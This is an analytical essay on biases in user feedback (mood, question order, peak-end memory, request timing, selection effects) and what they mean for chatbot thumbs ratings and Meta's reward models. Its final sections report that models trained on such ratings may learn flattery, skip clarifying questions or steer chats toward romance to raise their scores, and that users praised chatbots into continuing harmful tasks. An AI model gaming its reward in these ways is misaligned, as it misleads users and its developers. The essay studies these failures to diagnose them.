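Life satisfaction may be unusually stable, since people's jobs, health and marriages don't change with their mood. Mood could affect judgments of specific things more strongly, or in the opposite direction. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of experiments on mood and judgment, describes one in which participants answered questions in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the pleasant room were happier with their lives but less happy with their own housing, presumably because it seemed worse by comparison. In another experiment, people enjoyed funny film clips more after an upsetting film than after another funny one.

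A user who has just had a miserable hour might rate a decent answer lower because of their mood, or higher because the answer is a relief. The effect of mood also depends on what the question asks. Schwarz and Clore discuss readers judging whether a sad story succeeded in making them sad. Happy readers conclude that it failed, although they may well have enjoyed it. Similarly, a good mood might raise ratings of how pleasant a chatbot was but not of how thorough it was.

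### Question order

An earlier question can change the answer to a later one by bringing something to mind. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988) asked students how happy they were with life and also asked them about dating. When the question about life came first, the answers were practically unrelated (a correlation of −0.12). When the dating question came first, the correlation was 0.66. The students seemed to judge their whole lives by what they had just been asked to think about.

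This effect has shrunk too. Schimmack and Oishi (2005) repeated the experiment several times without finding the large difference, and when they pooled the published studies, most showed only small ones. Lucas summarizes their explanation: reminding people of love or health has little effect because they think of these anyway when judging their lives, and reminding them of the local bus service has little effect because they don't consider it relevant to how their lives are going.

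In Gallup's very large polling sample, Deaton (2012) found that people reported moderately lower life satisfaction if the interviewer had asked them about politics first. The effect disappeared when the interviewer asked a question in between that brought people's attention back to their own lives. Nobody has established why the effect arose, but a chatbot survey that asks whether the model refused anything before asking for an overall rating has a similar structure.

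Inconsistent answers are easy to mistake for an order effect. Lucas and two colleagues asked people the same question about life satisfaction at the beginning and end of an hour-long interview, and the two answers correlated at only 0.62. The later answer agreed with the answers people had given in earlier years just as well as the first one did. The questions in between had no major influence on the later answer and did not push it in a particular direction.

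### Endings and memory

People who rate a conversation at its end are rating it from memory. According to the peak-end rule, the usual theory of such memories, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one, and give little weight to how long it lasted.

*When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which people watched short films that ranged from pleasant scenes to an amputation. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other. Viewers rated their feelings continuously and gave an overall verdict at the end. A weighted average of the most extreme rating and the final rating predicted the verdict well, and including the film's length did not improve the prediction.

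Suppose a user's frustration over five chatbot answers, on a scale from 0 to 10, is 2, 8, 3, 2 and 1. The average of all five is 3.2, and the average of the peak (8) and the end (1) is 4.5. If the same five levels occur in an order that ends with the 8, the overall average is still 3.2, but the peak-end average is 8. Under the peak-end rule, a service that asks for feedback right after the worst moment is rated much more harshly for the same conversation than one that asks after the user's frustration has eased.

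Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested how the end of an experience affects people's memory of it. They recruited 682 patients at a Toronto hospital, who reported their pain every minute during the colonoscopy. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Staff opened the envelope with the patient's assignment only in the final stage, so they could not treat the two groups differently earlier on, and the patients never learned which group they were in. The patients rated the whole experience after the drugs had worn off.

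| Measure | Usual ending | Gentler, longer ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Gave the worst possible rating | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Because assignment was random, there is little doubt that the gentler ending changed the memory. The half-point difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, close to what remains of the mood effect.

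The gentler ending clearly improved patients' ratings, but the evidence that it made them more likely to return is much weaker. Redelmeier and colleagues followed the patients' billing records for a median of 5.3 years, and comparing return rates was the trial's main purpose. The five-point difference in return rates was not statistically significant until the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor had found. The adjustment had some justification, because by chance the gentler-ending group included more people who had never had a colonoscopy before and more people with normal findings, and both kinds of patient were less likely to return. But the researchers chose those three factors after seeing which ones predicted return, so the adjusted result is suggestive at best.

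In the same trial, the average pain patients reported had a correlation of 0.56 with the discomfort they remembered, compared with 0.44 for the worst moment, 0.33 for the last three minutes and 0.10 for the duration. Patients neglected duration, as the theory predicts, but their average pain was a better guide to their memory than the peak or the end alone.

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes and also found a large peak-end effect, about as large as the effect of the overall average. The peak and end of an experience are usually correlated with its average, so a strong peak-end effect does not prove that people give the peak and end too much weight.

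Researchers also disagree about why endings matter. Tully and Meyvis (2016), in *Questioning the End Effect*, reproduced the usual findings but concluded that people do not give a moment extra weight merely because it comes last, and that other processes account for the results. The end of a conversation often carries special information, since that is when the user finds out whether the code runs. Ganzach and Yaor (2019), in *The Retrospective Evaluation of Positive and Negative Affect*, reasoned that bad moments stick in the memory better than good ones, and so predicted that the end would matter more, and the peak less, for positive judgments than for negative ones. If so, a pleasant goodbye would do more to raise a user's enjoyment of a chat than to erase the memory of an insult in the middle of it. Users of Meta's AI characters tended to press thumbs-up around farewells, though those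 ratings were volunteered and each was nominally about one message.

### Asking at random moments

Experience sampling avoids much of the problem of memory by sending people short questions at random times of day about how they feel at that moment. Researchers can compare those reports with what the same people remember later.

Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, compared how 1,889 people in Germany and Poland felt in the moment with how they later remembered feeling. For four weeks, participants received four or five prompts a day to rate their happiness and other feelings. Afterwards, they remembered being happier than they had reported at the time, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also remembered being more anxious and stressed, by more than a full standard deviation when asked simply how they had felt over the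 past four weeks.

The wording of the later question made a big difference. When participants estimated their average answer to the earlier prompts, the gap for stress fell from 1.13 standard deviations to 0.46. These estimates also agreed best with the happiness people had reported at the time, with a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.58 for the question about the past four weeks. The happiest moment and the last one had no detectable extra influence on these estimates, and only a small one on ratings of happiness "in general". The average of the momentary reports explained 45.7 percent of the variation in the general ratings, and adding those two moments raised this to 48.1 percent.

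These comparisons treat the momentary reports as the truth, but many of those reports are missing. In the largest of the four samples, people answered an average of 66 prompts out of a possible 112 (four a day for four weeks). In the Polish sample, they answered about 49. The researchers had already dropped participants with fewer than ten usable reports, so the average among all participants was probably lower.

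If people skip prompts when they are busy or stressed, the method has the selection effects it was supposed to avoid. The samples can't show whether this happens, because a person who ignores a prompt leaves no record of how they felt. Skipping stressful moments would make the stress reported in the moment too low, so part of what looks like exaggerated memory could be missing data. It would also make the reported happiness too high, and people should then remember being less happy than they had reported. But they remembered being happier, so skipped bad moments can't be the whole explanation. The timing of the prompts might also contribute, since they stopped at 6 or 6:30 in the evening and missed whatever people enjoyed after work.

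Asking often can also change the answers. Lucas describes an experiment in which people who rated their own personality in several situations reported larger differences between the situations than people who each rated themselves in only one. The repeated question may have suggested that the researchers were looking for differences. He also notes that one-time ratings of life satisfaction agree with the judgments of friends and family at least as well as detailed reconstructions of a single day do. A chatbot that asks for feedback on every answer might similarly lead users to draw finer distinctions. Companies could reduce selection effects by asking at random moments, but repeated requests could still distort the answers in this way.

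### From surveys to AI training data

Much like survey respondents, paid annotators who label data for AI read a question, form a judgment and pick one of the options on the screen. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology Can Improve Training Data*, argue that AI developers should therefore draw on decades of research on how questionnaire design changes answers. Their paper proposes experiments but does not measure the effects.

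Some of the same researchers had already run such an experiment. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked annotators whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five versions of the task, which differed in whether the two questions shared a screen and which one came first. The share of tweets marked as hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions. The team then trained a separate set of language models on each version's labels, and the models differed in their accuracy and predictions.

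In a follow-up, *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), Beck, Eckman and colleagues found that the label annotators gave a tweet could depend partly on where it appeared in the series. Users who rate chatbot answers also see them in a series, but the order is rarely random because each answer depends on the earlier conversation.

These experiments establish that context can change ratings, but we can only guess how much it would change them for a thumb button. Suppose users' satisfaction with an answer follows a bell curve, and 80 percent are satisfied enough to press thumbs-up when prompted by a pop-up. If a bad mood lowers satisfaction by 0.15 standard deviations, as in the replications, about 76 percent of people in that mood would press it. If a fifth of all raters are in a bad mood, the overall share falls by only about one point. With an effect of 1.5 standard deviations, in the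 range of the early studies, 26 percent of people in a bad mood would press thumbs-up.

The small figure is the better starting point, but it comes from judgments of life as a whole. Mood may affect ratings of a chatbot's answer less, because the answer is still on the screen, or more, because a single click takes little thought. The moods in the experiments also had nothing to do with what people were judging, whereas a user's anger is often partly a response to the chatbot. Because the experimenters had almost everyone answer, their results can't show how many more people a bad mood would have prompted to give a rating.

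## Field studies of shops, courses and helplines

Shops, hotels and helplines usually get feedback from a minority of the people they serve, often only a few in a hundred, so studies of these services can show how the timing of a request changes who answers it.

### Reminders to review a purchase

In *Wait Just a Minute* (2024), Jung, Ryu and colleagues summarize two randomized experiments they ran with South Korean companies and published in the *Journal of Marketing* in 2023. The first took place at an online marketplace for tours and activities. Its app sent a reminder to 4,085 customers one, five, nine or thirteen days after their tour, and sent none to 4,038 others, who served as comparison groups. The second covered 291,954 customers of an online fashion store, with reminders after 16 to 30 hours, 30 to 40 hours, 7 days or 14 days.

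The earliest reminders backfired, and the latest ones worked:

| Reminder | Reviewed, with reminder | Reviewed, without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tours, next day | 6.32% | 12% |
| Fashion, 16 to 30 hours | 7.31% | 7.78% |
| Fashion, 14 days | 2.16% | 1.32% |

The tour figures, from the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Seeking reviews from online buyers?*, count reviews posted within a week. At the tour company, a reminder after five days also lowered the review rate, one after nine days made no difference, and one after thirteen days raised it. Late reminders helped most, although customers were still most likely to post early. At the fashion store, customers who got no reminder were about six times as likely to post in the earliest period as in the latest.

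The researchers think an early reminder feels like an order, so customers who already meant to write a review resent it and no longer want to, while two weeks later the same message helps those who have forgotten. Younger customers reacted more strongly against early reminders. But review counts can't show whether annoyance was the reason. Some customers may have swiped the message away before they had an opinion about the clothes, and then considered the matter closed.

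*When to Ask Customers for Feedback*, the researchers' advice to companies, reports that the timing had a negligible effect on the ratings, sentiment and length of reviews, and affected only how specific they were. So the tour company nearly halved the number of people who answered without noticeably changing their average ratings or sentiment. In the selection formula, the reminder seems to have changed the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied customers by about the same factor, which would leave any existing distortion in place.

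A small change in the average rating could also have gone undetected. If the fashion store's eight groups were equally large, the two-week reminder produced about 790 reviews and its comparison group about 480. If ratings typically vary by about one star, a difference of less than 0.1 stars between the two groups would be hard to tell from chance.

### Weekends and rain

A later study, *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews* (Bayerl, Schoenmueller and colleagues, 2025, *Journal of Marketing Research*), found a smaller difference. The study covered almost 400 million reviews from 33 platforms, including Amazon, Yelp and Glassdoor, where people review their employers. People gave lower ratings on weekends on 26 of the platforms. The difference averaged 0.04 stars and was largest on employer-review sites.

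A simple mood effect wouldn't explain the lower weekend ratings, because people are usually in a better mood on weekends. The researchers checked whether the things people reviewed were worse on weekends. Crowded restaurants could explain part of the effect on Yelp, but the effect remained at businesses that were equally busy all week, and the quality of an Amazon product doesn't depend on the day. On a legal advice site, clients rated weekday and weekend consultations almost identically (9.50 and 9.51), but they gave lower ratings when they wrote the review on a weekend.

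Bayerl and colleagues conclude that weekend ratings are lower mainly because of a selection effect, in which different people write on weekends. On average across the platforms, 64 percent of reviewers had written only on weekdays, 17 percent only on weekends and 19 percent on both. The weekend-only group rated about 0.05 stars lower than the weekday-only group, while people who wrote on both rated about 0.03 stars lower on weekends than on weekdays.

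This comparison is weaker than it looks, because anyone with a single review automatically falls into one of the first two groups. If that review was written on a Saturday, the data can't show whether the reviewer is generally harsh or was having a bad day. Among Amazon users with at least two reviews, the gap between the groups shrank to 0.02 stars, the same as the weekend change within individual Amazon reviewers. The wording of the reviews gives better support for selection. Weekend-only reviewers on Amazon used slightly fewer words about friends, family and other people, while those who wrote on both weekdays and weekends used such words equally often on each.

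The researchers also ran two randomized tests to find out whether a company could change its ratings by choosing which day to ask for reviews. In one, they recruited 1,000 Americans through a website for paid research and invited half of them on a Wednesday and half on a Saturday to review a restaurant, a hotel and a piece of software. On Wednesday 380 people gave usable answers, and on Saturday 281 did. The Saturday group had previously written fewer reviews. The average rating was 4.12 on Wednesday and 4.07 on Saturday, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

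In the other test, the software-review site OMR Reviews emailed 12,500 of its users, half on a Wednesday and half on a Saturday. Only 70 wrote a review. Their ratings averaged 8.03 out of ten after the Wednesday email and 7.61 after the Saturday one, again not a significant difference. With so few reviews, the result is compatible with anything from a Wednesday advantage of about 1.4 points to a Saturday advantage of about 0.6. This is too imprecise to support much, though Bayerl and colleagues treat it as support because it points in the expected direction.

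The two lines of research therefore conflict less than they appear to. Jung and colleagues varied how long the company waited, while Bayerl and colleagues looked mainly at the day of the week people wrote. The weekend effect is so small that even the fashion experiment would probably have missed it. Timing clearly changed how many people answered in every randomized test that measured response rates with enough people, but it didn't clearly change the average rating in any of them.

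Weather may matter slightly more. *Offline Context Affects Online Reviews* (Brandes and Dover, 2022) combined twelve years of hotel bookings and reviews with weather records. Bayerl and colleagues report that ratings in that study were 0.1 stars lower when it rained. Large surveys found almost no effect of weather on life satisfaction. The results may differ because hotel guests choose whether to write a review, so rain can affect who reviews as well as how they feel. *Understanding the “Holiday Effect” in Online Restaurant Ratings* (Deng, Xu and Ye) found that Chinese diners tended to give lower ratings on holidays, but restaurants may also be more crowded then.

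A difference of 0.04 stars matters little for a product with thousands of reviews. But Bayerl and colleagues calculate that up to 6 percent of products with only three or four reviews would gain half a star if nobody in the weekend-only group had rated them. They advise companies to ask for reviews on weekdays, though an AI company that did so would get less feedback from the people most inclined to complain.

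### Reviews with and without a request

Whether a service asks for feedback at all seems to matter more than which day it asks. Volunteered reviews often follow the J-shaped pattern that Hu, Zhang and Pavlou described in 2009, with many five-star ratings, a smaller number of one-star ratings and even fewer in between. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) recounts the usual explanation: people mostly buy things they expect to like, so buyers are more positive than the general public would be, and buyers with moderate opinions are less inclined to write reviews.

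Askalidis and Malthouse (2016), in *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews*, compared volunteered and solicited reviews of the same products, using 238,809 reviews from four online retailers of goods such as electronics, bedding and jewelry. Customers who responded to an email gave an average of 4.3 stars, and those who went to the website on their own gave 3.88. The volunteered reviews were almost twice as long, at about 300 characters compared with 160.

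Volunteered ratings also fell by about 0.0125 stars for each review a product had already received, so the twentieth would be roughly a quarter of a star below the first. Solicited ratings stayed level. People who reviewed on the website could see earlier ratings, while those who followed the email link could not, which may explain part of the difference.

When a retailer began emailing customers to ask for reviews, total reviews rose from about 30 a day to 38. Volunteered reviews fell from 30 a day to 19, but a comparison with the previous year suggests they would have fallen anyway. Their average rating stayed at about 3.8, while the overall average rose to 4.1. The emails seem to have brought in reviews from people who would not otherwise have written one, rather than changed the opinions of those who already did.

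However, customers were not randomly assigned to receive an email. The emails went only to confirmed buyers, and almost none of the people who wrote on their own were confirmed buyers. The comparison also doesn't show which average is closer to the truth, because the retailers didn't know what customers who didn't write reviews thought. Askalidis, Kim and Malthouse propose inviting a random sample of buyers without showing them existing reviews in the published version of the study, *Understanding and overcoming biases in online review systems* (2017).

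A hotel company did know something about its silent customers. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, used 389,789 private surveys that guests had filled in after their stay. The company invited a random quarter of these guests to publish a review as soon as they finished the survey. Because every guest in the data had already given a private rating, Karaman could see which opinions became public and which didn't. The estimates imply these chances that a guest would write a public review:

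| Private rating | Not invited | Invited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 out of 10 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 out of 10 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Without an invitation, the unhappiest guests were more than twice as likely to write as the happiest, and over six times as likely as those who gave a 7. With an invitation, the unhappiest and happiest were about equally likely to write, and the guests in between were much less underrepresented.

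Yet the average rating barely changed in Karaman's simulation of a typical hotel. It was 4.51 stars if the hotel invited every guest and 4.49 if it invited none, compared with a private average of 4.41. Without invitations, the extra angry reviews and the extra delighted ones partly canceled out. The public average was too high in both cases because there were so many happy guests. A company that looked only at its share of thumbs-up could miss a similar change in who was answering.

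These results conflict with the gap of about 0.4 stars at the online retailers. Karaman's design is stronger because invitations were random and every reviewer had stayed at the hotel. At the retailers, some of the gap may have come from differences between confirmed buyers and other reviewers. The effect may also differ between hotels and shops. *How Firm Strategies Affect Consumer Biases in Online Reviews* compares four ways large hospitality companies collect reviews, and also reports that unprompted reviews tend to have lower ratings.

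The private ratings are also an imperfect standard, because only about 2 percent of the guests who received the survey filled it in, and Karaman could include only members of the hotel's loyalty program. The study therefore shows how well public reviews represent that small group, not all the hotel's guests.

The hotel's invitation had a high acceptance rate, while next-day reminders failed. The invitation reached people who had just chosen to give feedback, and agreeing to one request may have made them more willing to agree to another. A phone notification interrupts people who are doing something else. A chatbot that asks for a reason right after a user presses a thumb button is more like the hotel's invitation, and an unexpected pop-up is more like the notification.

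Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019) argue in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?* that guests with middling experiences forget about reviewing sooner, which is another reason emails can bring back people with moderate opinions. In their experiment with a European travel site, which covered 189,842 hotel bookings, the first email went out one, two, five or nine days after the trip. They counted ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 6 on the site's six-point scale as extreme. On the first day after the trip, 55 percent of reviews were extreme among customers due to receive the email that day, compared with 61 percent among those whose email was still to come.

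In their model, *N* guests have a given kind of experience. Each day a share *r* of those still thinking about a review posts one, and a share *φ* of the rest forgets. The expected number of reviews on day *t* is

$$N\,r\,[(1-r)(1-\varphi)]^{t-1}$$

Suppose 1,000 guests had an extreme experience and 1,000 a moderate one, and 1 percent of those who still remember post a review each day. If 10 percent of the extreme group and 30 percent of the moderate group forget each day, about 5.6 extreme and 1.6 moderate reviews arrive on the sixth day, so 78 percent are extreme. An email reminding everyone who has not yet posted would raise that day's reviews to about 9.6 extreme and 9.7 moderate, so about half would be extreme.

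The experiment supports the idea that emails bring in more moderate reviewers, but reminding people who forgot isn't the only way they could do this. Karaman's results would also fit the explanation that emails persuade people who remembered but hadn't thought their opinion worth posting.

Asking for feedback in one place may also reduce complaints in another. In January 2014, the hotel company tested its invitations for a week at about 250 hotels. Karaman estimates that the American hotels among them received 48 percent fewer one-star reviews on TripAdvisor over a 120-day period than they otherwise would have. One week of invitations seems unlikely to have had such a large and lasting effect, and the study found no significant change for any other rating. Even so, a company that adds a pop-up should check whether people stop using its other feedback buttons.

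### Asking after success

Apple advises developers to ask for ratings when users are likely to be satisfied, so the timing of a request depends on how well things have gone. Google is more cautious. It advises Android developers to wait until people have used an app enough to give useful feedback, and tells them not to ask a question such as "Do you like the app?" before the rating request. An app could use the answers to send people who say "yes" to the public store and people who say "no" to a private complaint form.

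Marketers call this practice review gating. A business can do this without a preliminary question if it knows which customers had a good experience. Karaman mentions reports of hotels that used TripAdvisor's invitation service only for guests they expected to write positive reviews, and therefore checked whether the hotel company in the study had done so. The company had invited about 25 percent of guests at every level of satisfaction.

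Google forbids businesses to solicit only positive reviews on Maps. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, likewise tells marketers not to ask only people they think will leave good reviews. These rules protect shoppers from misleading public scores. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings inside a chatbot are private, but a pop-up that appears only after completed tasks selects people in much the same way. The effect on the data is the same whether the company wanted better ratings or only wanted to avoid interrupting people at a bad time.

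### Course evaluations

Students at many universities fill in course evaluation forms together at the end of a session. Most of those present answer, so these forms are useful for studying state effects. Hessler and colleagues (2018) ran a randomized trial in an emergency-medicine course for 118 third-year medical students in Germany. They divided the students into 20 small groups and put 500 grams of chocolate cookies in the room for ten of the groups. All the groups had the same teachers, content and course material.

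Of the 118 students, 112 completed the evaluation. Those with cookies rated the teachers 0.68 standard deviations higher and the course material 0.66 higher. These effects are large, more than four times the 0.15 that remained when researchers repeated the experiments on mood and life satisfaction. But the students in each group shared one session, so the 20 groups provide less information than 112 students taking the course separately would. A lively discussion in two or three groups could have noticeably changed the results.

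The cookies were there during the class, not just when the students filled in the form. They may have made the session more pleasant, in which case a higher rating of the session would be partly fair. But they can't have improved the course material, so the higher ratings of the material look like a state effect or an attribution error. Youmans and Jee (2007) separated the treat from the teaching more cleanly. Someone other than the instructor offered students chocolate just before they filled in their evaluations, and the students who were offered it gave somewhat higher ratings.

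An exam can change an evaluation in a different way, because it gives students some idea of how well they did in the course. Arnold (2009) studied almost 3,000 evaluations at a Dutch university, where students could fill in the form from one week before the final exam to one week after it. Ratings submitted after the exam were similar to earlier ones among students who passed, but lower on several questions among those who failed.

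Arnold suggests that students who failed blamed the course to protect their self-esteem. But they may also have learned from failing that the teaching left out something important, which would make their later ratings better informed. The students also chose when to answer, so those who waited until after a bad exam may have been the ones with a complaint. Similarly, a user whose program crashes an hour after the chatbot called it finished may give a thumbs-down out of embarrassment, because of new information, or both.

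### Crisis lines

A crisis line has to decide whether to ask anything of a person who may be in danger, and it often loses contact when the conversation ends. In research on American telephone lines in 2003 and 2004, later follow-ups missed at least half of the callers assessed. Kalafat, Gould and colleagues (2007) assessed 1,617 callers who were in crisis but not suicidal, and 801 (about 50 percent) took part in a follow-up in the next weeks. In a companion study, Gould, Kalafat and colleagues (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers during their calls, and 380 (35 percent) took part later.

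The callers the researchers most needed to hear from again were therefore the hardest to follow up with. Suicidal callers became less suicidal during the call, and those who took part in the follow-up reported further declines in hopelessness and psychological pain. There is no later report from the other 705, who may have recovered and wanted to forget the call or may have been doing worse.

The best predictor of later suicidality was how strong callers said their intent to die was when asked at the end of the call. So even someone in acute distress can give an immediate answer that helps predict what happens next. But these callers were describing their own condition, not rating the counselor.

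Those two kinds of question can give very different impressions of the same service. Gould and colleagues later studied surveys that people completed after texting or chatting with crisis lines. Among suicidal users of Crisis Text Line who answered, nearly 90 percent called the conversation helpful, but only about half said they were less suicidal afterward. In a study of the national suicide-prevention chat service, about two-thirds of suicidal users found the chat helpful and just under half felt less suicidal.

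The higher figures could still be true despite the gap, because a person can be grateful for a kind conversation that did not reduce the danger. But a company can't tell from a thumbs-up after a conversation about suicide whether the user is safer. The survey also misses people who leave abruptly or are too distressed to fill in a form, and the service can't assume that they would have answered like the others.

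## What the records of chatbot ratings show

Chatbot users rate very few answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examines nine weeks of records from Cider Chat, a coding assistant that Google's programmers use. Every answer has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The 372 programmers in the sample wrote about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations. They rated about 200 answers (0.6 percent) in about 120 conversations (2 percent).

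That is roughly one rating for every two programmers over nine weeks. Each rated conversation had an average of 1.7 ratings, so there were fewer separate occasions for rating than there were ratings. If a few people left most of them, the ratings mainly reflect those people's work.

Nam and colleagues used a language model to look for feedback in the programmers' messages. About 7 percent of all messages had a negative tone and 1 percent a positive one, so the text provided a signal about 13 times as often as the thumbs ratings did. Human readers agreed with the model's label for 75 percent of a sample. The thumbs ratings also tended to match the model's labels, but only 32 answers had both a thumbs rating and a clearly positive or negative reply.

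Conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns on average, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. A pop-up after the eighth message would therefore reach a more frustrated group than one after the third. Programmers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were also slightly less likely to use the tool in the next four (a correlation of 0.15). A survey sent weeks later to people who still use the tool would miss some of the unhappiest users.

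### Where in a conversation feedback falls

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied feedback that users typed without being asked, in two public collections of chats. WildChat users got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out and compare models. The researchers read just over 100 conversations and marked every message that reacted to the chatbot's previous answer.

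| User's message | With feedback, LMSYS | With feedback, WildChat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Most of this feedback was negative, and praise was rare. But "negative" here includes rephrasing a request and asking for something the answer left out. A user who asks the chatbot to label the y-axis of a plot may be happy with the rest of the plot. The LMSYS shares are also too high to represent the site, because those conversations came from an earlier collection of chats that contained feedback.

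Satisfied users often leave, which helps explain why later messages are so negative. Suppose every answer satisfies 60 percent of its readers, and satisfied readers never write again. Every message after a user's first would then be a complaint, although most readers liked each answer. A company that collected feedback only from long conversations would conclude that its chatbot hardly ever succeeds.

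Users sometimes praise a chatbot for going along with requests it should have refused. Liu and colleagues used a language model to find 1,000 prompts in each collection that led to praise, and saw examples of this when they read some of them. They also scored the prompts for toxicity with a standard tool, and in both collections these prompts were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In LMSYS, some users praised the chatbot to get it to continue with a harmful task. The language model often mistook other messages for feedback, which would have made the groups look more alike.

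Praise could mean different things in different products. The prompts that led to praise were the clearest and most specific of all the groups in WildChat, but the poorest in LMSYS. A model trained on WildChat to repeat whatever earned praise might therefore learn to do hard tasks well, while one trained the same way on LMSYS might learn to comply with harmful requests.

Unlike a thumbs rating, written feedback often names the fault. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, with and without access to the complaint. Training on the rewrites that took account of the complaint improved results on a test of short questions but not on a test of longer, more complex ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports more favorable results, with models fixing 9 to 32 percent more problems when they could use the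 feedback, although AI judges often preferred the versions written without it.

The disagreement may partly come from who judges the answers. In the LMSYS data, Liu and colleagues' reward model preferred the rewrite based on the user's complaint in 48 percent of comparisons when it could see the complaint, but in only 19 percent when it couldn't. Without the complaint, a judge has little basis for preferring the answer that addresses it.

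### Four patterns in Meta's thumbs

The fullest account of how thumbs ratings affect a reward model comes from Meta's AI characters. Users give these ratings as emoji reactions to a character's latest message, so each one nominally judges a single reply. Nie and colleagues found four biases in these reactions, each of which would distort a reward model differently.

Users often leave clarifying questions unrated, so a model can score lower for asking one. Suppose someone asks a character for a wedding toast. If the character first asks who is getting married, 0.1 percent of users give the question a thumbs-up and 2 percent give one to the toast that follows. If it guesses and writes a generic toast, 1 percent give that toast a thumbs-up. Asking first gets about twice as many thumbs-ups over the whole exchange, but a system that scores one reply at a time compares 0.1 percent with 1 percent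 and favors guessing. A model trained this way would learn to skip the question and write a long answer that covers several possibilities.

Meta's reinforcement learning was open to this error because it scored one reply at a time. The system took a fixed piece of conversation and trained the model only on the next message, so it could not reward a question for improving a later answer.

The peak-end rule may help explain why users pressed thumbs-up around farewells, which included thanks and flattery, but users may also have been too busy to rate anything earlier. If they meant to rate the whole conversation, the thumbs-up may be deserved, and the error is in crediting it to the last message. A model trained on these ratings would learn to flatter users and say goodbye, perhaps in the middle of a conversation. Nie and colleagues compare the problem to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in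 ChatGPT.

A predictor can exploit the differences between types of use. Suppose 90 percent of the thumbs ratings in romantic role-play are positive, compared with 60 percent in image generation. A predictor that detects only the type of use can score every role-play reply 0.9 and every image reply 0.6. Its average predictions will be exactly right, but it can't distinguish a good role-play reply from a bad one. A model trained on its scores would learn little about quality, and it could raise its own score by steering an ambiguous chat toward romance. The imbalance can be much larger. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a product in which selection bias differed between types of interaction by a factor of more than 28.

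Because the predictors gave weight to earlier turns, they could score a dull reply too high after ten cheerful messages, or an excellent correction too low after a quarrel. A model trained on these scores might then learn to write the kind of reply that usually appears in happy conversations. Apologies mostly follow mistakes, for example, so a predictor might score an apology low even when the user deserves one.

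Nie and colleagues give no figures for any of the four patterns, so farewells could account for 2 percent of all thumbs-up ratings or 40 percent. Those two cases would call for very different responses. The descriptions are still useful evidence because they come from engineers who were trying to use the ratings and had no reason to exaggerate the ratings' flaws.

### Why Meta used thumbs only to rank answers

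Meta used the predicted thumbs-up in rejection sampling rather than as a direct reward. Its engineers took a real conversation, had a model write several possible next messages and scored them all. If the best one scored above a set threshold, it was added to a collection of examples for the next version to imitate. The predicted thumbs-up was an extra score in this ranking, alongside the score from a reward model trained on annotators' choices.

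Using the predictor only to rank replies limits the damage a biased score can do, because ranking can only pick from replies that existing models already write. Reinforcement learning keeps pushing a model toward higher scores, which may lead it to kinds of replies that no user has rated and that the predictor can't score reliably. If the predictor overrates flattery, ranking may select the most flattering candidate, but it doesn't reward the model for writing even more flattering replies.

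Ranking also removes some of the bias. The candidates all answer the same message in the same conversation, so they share the type of use and the user's earlier mood. If these add the same amount to every score, they don't change which candidate wins. Ranking doesn't help with clarifying questions or farewells, because the candidates can differ in whether they ask a question, guess or say good night.

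The threshold could reintroduce some of the removed bias. If the predicted thumbs rating counts toward it, cheerful conversations and popular types of use will pass more often, and the next version will learn from more of them. Nie and colleagues had a similar problem with their reward model trained on annotators' choices, which gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations. When they selected prompts with low average scores to find difficult ones, role-play and romantic prompts were overrepresented fourfold. They switched to selecting prompts where the candidate replies' scores varied widely.

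In a small study, the predicted thumbs-up and the predicted continuation of the chat mostly matched the annotator-based reward model on which versions of the chatbot were better. This suggests the signals contain some information about quality. But annotators may like flattery too, so the match could reflect a shared bias.

The two user signals also have different faults. Users may give a goodbye a thumbs-up but will rarely send another message after it, while a user who is still arguing with the character will write again at once. Using both signals might therefore cancel out some of the farewell bias, although Nie and colleagues don't report testing this.

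They also cite the failure of version 12 of the character model as a reason for caution. For each new version, the team measured how often a reward model preferred its replies to those of the previous version. Successful versions usually won 50 to 65 percent of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7 percent on conversations from ordinary users but only 43.7 percent on conversations from internal testing. When Meta tested it on real users for seven days, active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9 percent. The previous version had raised engagement by 18.2 percent.

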